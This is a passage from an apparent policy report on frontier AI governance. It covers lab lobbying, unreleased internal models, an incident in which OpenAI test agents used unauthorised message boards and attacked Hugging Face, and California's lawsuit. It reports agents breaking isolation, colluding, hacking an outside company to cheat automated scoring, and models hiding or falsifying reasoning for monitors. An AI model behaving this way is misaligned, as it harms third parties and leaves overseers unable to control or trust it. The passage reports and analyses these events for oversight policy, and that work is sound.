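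Companies have also lobbied in Europe while publicly supporting regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, and the final Act did not classify them that way. Other companies and some governments wanted the same change, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure.

A government that relies on a company's models has more to lose from regulating that company harshly. But as a large customer, it can also put pressure on the company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen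 as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The company claims to have many of the same worries about safety as Anthropic, but critics object that its agreement permits a wide variety of military work, even the surveillance of Americans.

The dispute complicates the idea that rival companies check one another. Competition kept the government from depending on a single supplier, as Davidson and colleagues would want, but it also meant that one company's refusal did little to stop the government from getting what it wanted from another. Rivals are probably better at exposing each other's faults than at jointly refusing a powerful customer.

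### Models that outsiders never see

A company that needs revenue has to release its models, but one with plenty of money and chips can keep its best model in-house. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a system, which it called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, two of its earlier models.

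The gap between private and public models seems to have grown since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

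Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Companies could also keep future frontier models for internal use. That would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but it would also give a company the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Mills does not name the sources, and people who fear a technology may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But outsiders have seen some of what private models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents used others to break into Hugging Face. Outsiders learned of the proof because Anthropic chose to publish it, and of the break-in because it harmed another company.

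### What outsiders could have known in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. By Wijk and colleagues' count, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scoring. They apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn from its data how the scoring worked.

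| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Agents use unauthorised message boards during training | August, from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 8 July | Agents in the cybersecurity test start the main message board | August |
| 11 July | About 700 agents are attacking Hugging Face | 21 July, from OpenAI's announcement |
| By November | OpenAI has told state investigators of more than 80 losses of control in testing | 16 November, from California's lawsuit |

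The public learned of OpenAI's part in the attack about ten days after it peaked, and of the earlier message boards at least two months after they appeared. Satellite images or a power meter would not have helped, because the agents were using ordinary computing in data centres where such work is normal.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If so, a rule requiring OpenAI to report everything it knew would have produced no warning during the attack. An evaluator with direct access to the logs might have noticed the messages, which averaged about 14,000 a day, but OpenAI's own monitors might have noticed them too.

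The complaint also alleges that, in the preceding weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If so, an outsider with access could have raised the alarm before the attack. It is unclear whether the attack counts as a critical safety incident that OpenAI had to report under California's SB 53.

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days, gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them interview nine researchers. They called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, although the investigators could say whether it had removed something important.

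These limits excluded the most useful questions for preventing another attack. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator recalls that they started work a week before OpenAI's Black Hat talk revealed key facts, so even the scope was settled early.

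A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, required by law if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Airlines cannot decide which questions crash investigators may ask, and the same standard seems sensible for serious incidents here.

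### California's lawsuit

The lawsuit shows that a state can make a company reveal more than it volunteers. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. The others may have been less serious, but the public could not judge incidents it did not know about.

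Bonta's claims against OpenAI rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisances, so he did not need a new AI law. He accuses the company of endangering the public and misleading it about safety. The court has not yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

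That reply has some support. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by an OpenAI model. The problem therefore looks common across the industry, but that does not excuse poor monitoring at OpenAI.

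The fines alone would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

about as much as the investigators spent on AI services in six days. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices, which could matter much more.

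Concentration made this case easier in one respect, because a single state could pursue one of the world's leading developers in its own courts. A country where no frontier developer is based would have much less leverage. The lawsuit also came four months after the attack, which would be far too late to stop a coup or an AI system that was still spreading.

### The power of the monitor

Stronger oversight would reduce these dangers, but it would also give power to whoever runs it. A government that could see every large training run would know which companies were ahead and which chips to seize. If it could also approve or refuse access to models, it could reward its friends. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, June 2026) reported this worry among investors and executives, who wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about access. Fixed rules are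 harder to abuse, although one start-up founder warned that laboratories could game the benchmarks those rules rely on.

The economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, Garrido-Merchán explains, the monitors were either users of the resource or accountable to them. This principle is hard to apply to frontier AI. If the users are the companies that hold the chips, monitors who answer to them have the same weakness as today's embedded evaluators. Everyone else is also at risk, but there are far too many people to supervise an inspector directly.

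Legislatures and courts would have to do much of that work for them. A country could give one agency the chip records and another the right to test models, and require a judge's approval to compel access to a company's systems. A president who wanted to misuse the information would then need several institutions to cooperate. The agencies would need enough human staff who could refuse an improper order, because an inspectorate run mostly by AI could be vulnerable to the same hidden loyalties it was trying to detect.
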